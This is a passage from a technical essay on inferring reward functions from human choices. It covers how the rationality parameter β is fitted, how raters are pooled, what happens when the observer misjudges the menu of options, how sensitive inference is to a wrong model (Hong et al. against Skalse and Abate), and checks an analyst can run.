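In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal and colleagues estimate β by asking people to pursue a reward function that the observer already knows. Their simulated agents moved around a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, where each colour had a different reward. The observer fitted β to five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions, then used it to infer an unknown reward function from five more. For agents that were Boltzmann-rational, the average error in β was about 0.05 to 0.06, and the fitted value worked nearly as well as the true one.

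With so little feedback, overestimating β was worse than underestimating it. In the canteen example, a single choice of salad has a probability of 9% under the true rewards if the observer assumes β̂ = 1, but 0.0045% if the observer assumes β̂ = 5. The second observer would therefore treat one careless choice as strong evidence against the true rewards.

Fitting β also helped with some agents that weren't Boltzmann-rational. One simulated agent planned short-sightedly and gave too much weight to the most intense moments. On a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is no better than random, the regret was 0.37 with β̂ = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with a correct model of both biases. But fitting β made no difference for over-optimistic agents, because no single β described them well across different reward functions.

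Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately awkward, with the grid running at six steps a second and the player's piece sliding on unless they pressed a key. Fitting β to four of the reward functions improved inference about the fifth when the observer used demonstrations (p = 0.02), and more clearly when the observer chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It did not significantly improve inference from comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly.

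This is good evidence that β depends on the task, though seven people are too few to show how much it varies between individuals. The method also assumes that people pursue points on a screen as carefully as they pursue their own goals, which the study didn't test. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β even between individual comparisons, lowering it where a cognitive bias is likely.

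### Pooling people

Datasets of human comparisons usually combine choices from many people. If those people all have the same rewards and the same β, assuming the wrong value of β doesn't change the ranking the observer infers, but ignoring differences in β between people may change it.

Suppose careful raters with β = 2 compare soup with salad, while hurried raters with β = 0.4 compare curry with salad. Soup's true reward is 1 higher than salad's, so the log-odds of choosing soup are 2. Curry's true reward is 2 higher than salad's, but the log-odds of choosing curry are only 0.8. An observer who pools the answers and assumes β = 1 concludes that soup's reward is 1.2 higher than curry's, when it is 1 lower. This happens because the raters' care is correlated with what they compare, so assigning comparisons to raters at random would help.

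The observer can also record who gave each answer and fit a separate β for each person, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes as a common approach. Standard training discards this information and therefore, according to *PEBS* (2026), treats differences in how people use a rating scale as differences in reward.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each expert a trust parameter, which plays the role of β and can be negative for someone who systematically prefers the worse option. If the experts judge enough of the same comparisons, the data determine all the rewards and trust parameters up to one shift and one scale factor, which can be negative. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust parameter would therefore fit the answers equally well, so the observer has to assume that a particular expert, or most of them, tends to prefer the better option.

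Separate values of β don't help if people want different things. Suppose six raters in ten prefer answer A to answer B by 2, and the other four prefer B by 6, all with β = 1. B's average reward is higher by 1.2, but A wins 53% of the comparisons, so the fitted model gives A a slightly higher reward. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) explains that even with unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry estimate follows the Borda rule, which ranks options by how often they win, not by average reward.

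A win rate of 53% could also come from a group whose members all prefer A very slightly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the mix of preferences in a group requires rankings of at least three answers, not just pairwise choices. *Response Time Enhances Alignment* looks for the missing information in how long people take to decide, using a model in which evidence for one option builds up until it reaches a boundary. It assumes everyone has the same boundary, which amounts to assuming everyone has the same β.

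### A misjudged menu

The observer can also be wrong about which options the agent had. If the canteen runs out of salad every other day and the observer doesn't notice, salad's share of lunches halves. The estimated reward for salad, relative to the other dishes, is too low by 0.74 however long the study lasts. The estimated gap between curry and soup is still correct, because under the Boltzmann rule their odds don't depend on whether salad is available.

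In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

In simulations on four grids with lava and a goal, the agent demonstrated the best route from its own list of routes, while the observer assumed a different list. Regret was the reward lost compared with an observer who had the right list.

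| Observer's list compared with the agent's | Best route | Mean regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has routes the other lacks | On both lists | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| Observer's list contains all of the agent's and more | Only on the observer's | 0.228 | 1.6 |
| Each has routes the other lacks | Only on the observer's | 2.059 | 24.7 |

The median regret was zero in every case, so most mistakes about the list did no harm. The very large losses occurred when the agent's demonstration was the worst route on the observer's list. For example, an agent might take a long route through lava because its only alternative is even worse. If the observer thinks that shorter, safer routes were available, the agent will seem to prefer long routes through lava.

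Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a list that is too long, since it will probably include the worse options that the agent rejected. That guards against inferring the opposite of the truth, but the peanut mistake came from such a list. When the observer can record the menu, doing so is better than guessing.

### How much can a slightly wrong model hurt?

Nobody has an exact model of human choice, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct rewards. Two groups of researchers have reached seemingly contradictory conclusions about this.

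*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) begins with a pessimistic theorem about continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any dataset, there is an agent whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, and for whom every recorded action is the most likely one. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the agent's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. These are a negligible share of the agent's possible actions, so the overall difference is tiny, but maximum likelihood uses only the recorded actions.

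An agent like this would have to be designed around one particular dataset. Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice, and prove a better result for agents whose choices respond smoothly to the reward. They require the logarithm of every action's probability to be strongly concave in the reward parameters, which means that it curves downwards at a rate of at least some c > 0. Roughly, an action that becomes less popular as a reward parameter rises can't become more popular again later. Then

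expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence from the agent's behaviour to the model's

In the canteen with β = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, c is about 0.12. The KL divergence caused by 10% random choices is 0.0040. With unlimited data, the squared errors for the three dishes add up to at most 0.068, so no single reward can be wrong by more than 0.26. This is much closer to the actual error of 0.16 than the earlier bound of 0.74. But c depends on the probability of the rarest choice. At β = 5, c is only 0.0017, so the bound is much weaker.

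Hong and colleagues then tested how errors in the model of the agent relate to errors in the inferred reward. In three simulated grids, they varied how strongly the agent overestimated its control over its movements or undervalued future rewards. In a spacecraft-landing game, they varied how well the agent understood its engines and how long it had practised. Small errors in the model always went with small errors in the reward.

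They also recorded ten people playing the landing game. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then gave the observer a series of models that ranged from near-perfect play to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the reward error. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and the series was built so that each model moved directly towards the correct one. A real attempt to improve a model of human behaviour may fix one bias but leave another that the first had been cancelling out.

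Skalse and Abate (2024) are much more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object to squared distance because two reward functions can be close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. Their measure compares reward functions after removing all differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, including overall scale. It is 0 if the rankings agree and at most 1.

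They prove that, by this measure, no continuous model of behaviour is robust to small changes in the observed policy. In the canteen, rewards of 0.01, 0 and −0.01 produce choice probabilities that differ by at most 0.7 percentage points from those produced by −0.01, 0 and 0.01, so a tiny error in the model can lead an observer to infer one set of rewards when the other is true. The two sets rank the dishes in opposite orders, which Skalse and Abate's measure counts as the largest possible error. But the sup-norm error is 0.02, and the agent loses 0.02 in reward if the observer orders the wrong dish. The theorem is therefore compatible with the bound of 2μ/(βκ), which limits the size of the error but doesn't guarantee the correct ranking of nearly equal options.

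Skalse and Abate's results on discount factors and transition probabilities are harder to dismiss. As in the bus problem, the reward can contain a term v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) that never affects the agent's choices, however large v is. But the term cancels only for the agent's own γ. An observer who assumes a slightly different discount factor γ̂ is left with an error of |γ − γ̂| times the average size of v(s′), which can be arbitrarily large. They prove that the optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models all fail in this way for any error in γ, however small. A similar argument applies to any error in the transition probabilities.

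In the bus engine example, an observer who knows some of the rewards can avoid large errors from a wrong discount factor. Suppose the manager's γ is 0.9 but the observer assumes 0.85 and knows that replacing an engine has a reward of 0 in both states. The estimated rewards for keeping an engine are then 1.99 when it is sound and 0.93 when it is worn, close to the true values of 2 and 1. Knowing the reward for replacement rules out the very large values of v that the theorem relies on. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid their negative results, provided that the true reward satisfies the restriction. By contrast, Hong and colleagues' general bound for a wrong discount factor is useless here, because it only limits the KL divergence to 27.

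The optimistic reading, that a better model of the agent reliably reduces the worst possible error, seems right for a small fixed menu where no option is very rare, and for sequential problems in which the observer has good independent knowledge of some rewards. The pessimistic reading is right when the observer allows every reward function in an MDP, or needs to correctly rank options that the agent hardly distinguishes. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on their bound when its conditions fail could lead to catastrophically bad inference without anyone noticing.

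### Checks an analyst can run

The most common check is held-out likelihood. The analyst fits the model to some of the choices and calculates how probable it makes the rest. This exposes overfitting and can show that one model predicts better than another. But it can't test the Boltzmann rule on a single menu, where the rule can reproduce any set of positive frequencies. It would exactly fit even the agent who chose at random 10% of the time. Similarly, in an MDP, every policy that gives each action a positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward function. Holding out whole menus or environments instead of individual choices makes the check more demanding, but it still can't detect a wrong β that is the same for everyone, because rescaling R keeps βR unchanged.

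A more direct test of the choice rule is to check whether the odds between two options change when a third is added to the menu, since under the Boltzmann rule they shouldn't. Suppose the canteen offers curry and soup, then adds a second pot of the same curry. If the agent doesn't care which pot its curry comes from, the odds of the first pot against soup halve. About 190 lunches with each menu would give an 80% chance of detecting this change at the usual 5% significance level. The random choices are far harder to detect. Adding curry to a menu of soup and salad changes the log-odds between soup and salad by only 0.09, so the same test would take about 17,300 lunches with each menu.

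Testing for every possible violation at once is harder still. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) proves that the number of choices needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as √d, where d is the sum of the sizes of all the menus. For all possible menus of two or more dishes from a list of 20, √d is about 3,200. For a list of 40, it is 4.7 million, or 39 if the menus are only pairs. The paper also describes the poor record of the standard tests, which economists have used since 1977. In simulations, some often rejected the rule when it was true, even with very large samples, and failed to reject it when it was false. It is therefore better to test for a specific violation that seems likely, such as similar options competing with each other.

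To check stability over time, the analyst can estimate the rewards separately from the first and second halves of the record. A difference may mean that the agent is still learning, or that its tastes or the menu have changed. If all the log-odds have grown by the same factor, the agent may simply have become more careful. With 1,000 lunches in total, salad's reward would have to shift by about 0.4 for an 80% chance of detection, so smaller changes will usually go unnoticed. The comparison cannot detect a stable bias, such as a lasting false belief about the salad.

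Coverage counts take a few minutes and catch some of the worst problems. The analyst lists how often each option was available and how often the agent chose it, or how often the agent took each action in each state. For comparisons, the analyst also checks that the comparison graph is connected. An option chosen fewer than about ten times needs more data or an outside limit on its reward. The analyst can't tell from a low count alone whether the agent disliked the option or never noticed it.

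In a simulated recovery test, the analyst makes up rewards, simulates an agent that follows the assumed model, and applies the estimator to the agent's choices, using a dataset with the same size and structure as the real one. If the estimates are far from the made-up rewards, the study is too small, the design can't identify the rewards, or the code has a bug. Such a test in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* showed that choices with uncertain outcomes carried little information about some of the model's parameters. Passing the test is not evidence that real people follow the model, because the simulated agent was built to follow it.

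The analyst can fix that weakness by simulating agents who break the assumptions. In the canteen example, an observer who assumes β = 1 and a full menu would get these estimates from unlimited data.

| What is really happening | Curry | Soup | Salad | Sup-norm error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of choices are random | 0.87 | −0.04 | −0.84 | 0.16 |
| Half the choices come from someone with β = 0.5, half from someone with β = 1.5 | 0.91 | −0.07 | −0.84 | 0.16 |
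| Salad is unavailable every other day | 1.25 | 0.25 | −1.49 | 0.49 |
| The agent's β is 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

An analyst who considers one of these departures plausible should add the error it would cause to the margin for sampling error. Once the sampling error is much smaller than the other errors, recording the menu or measuring β is a better use of time than counting more lunches.
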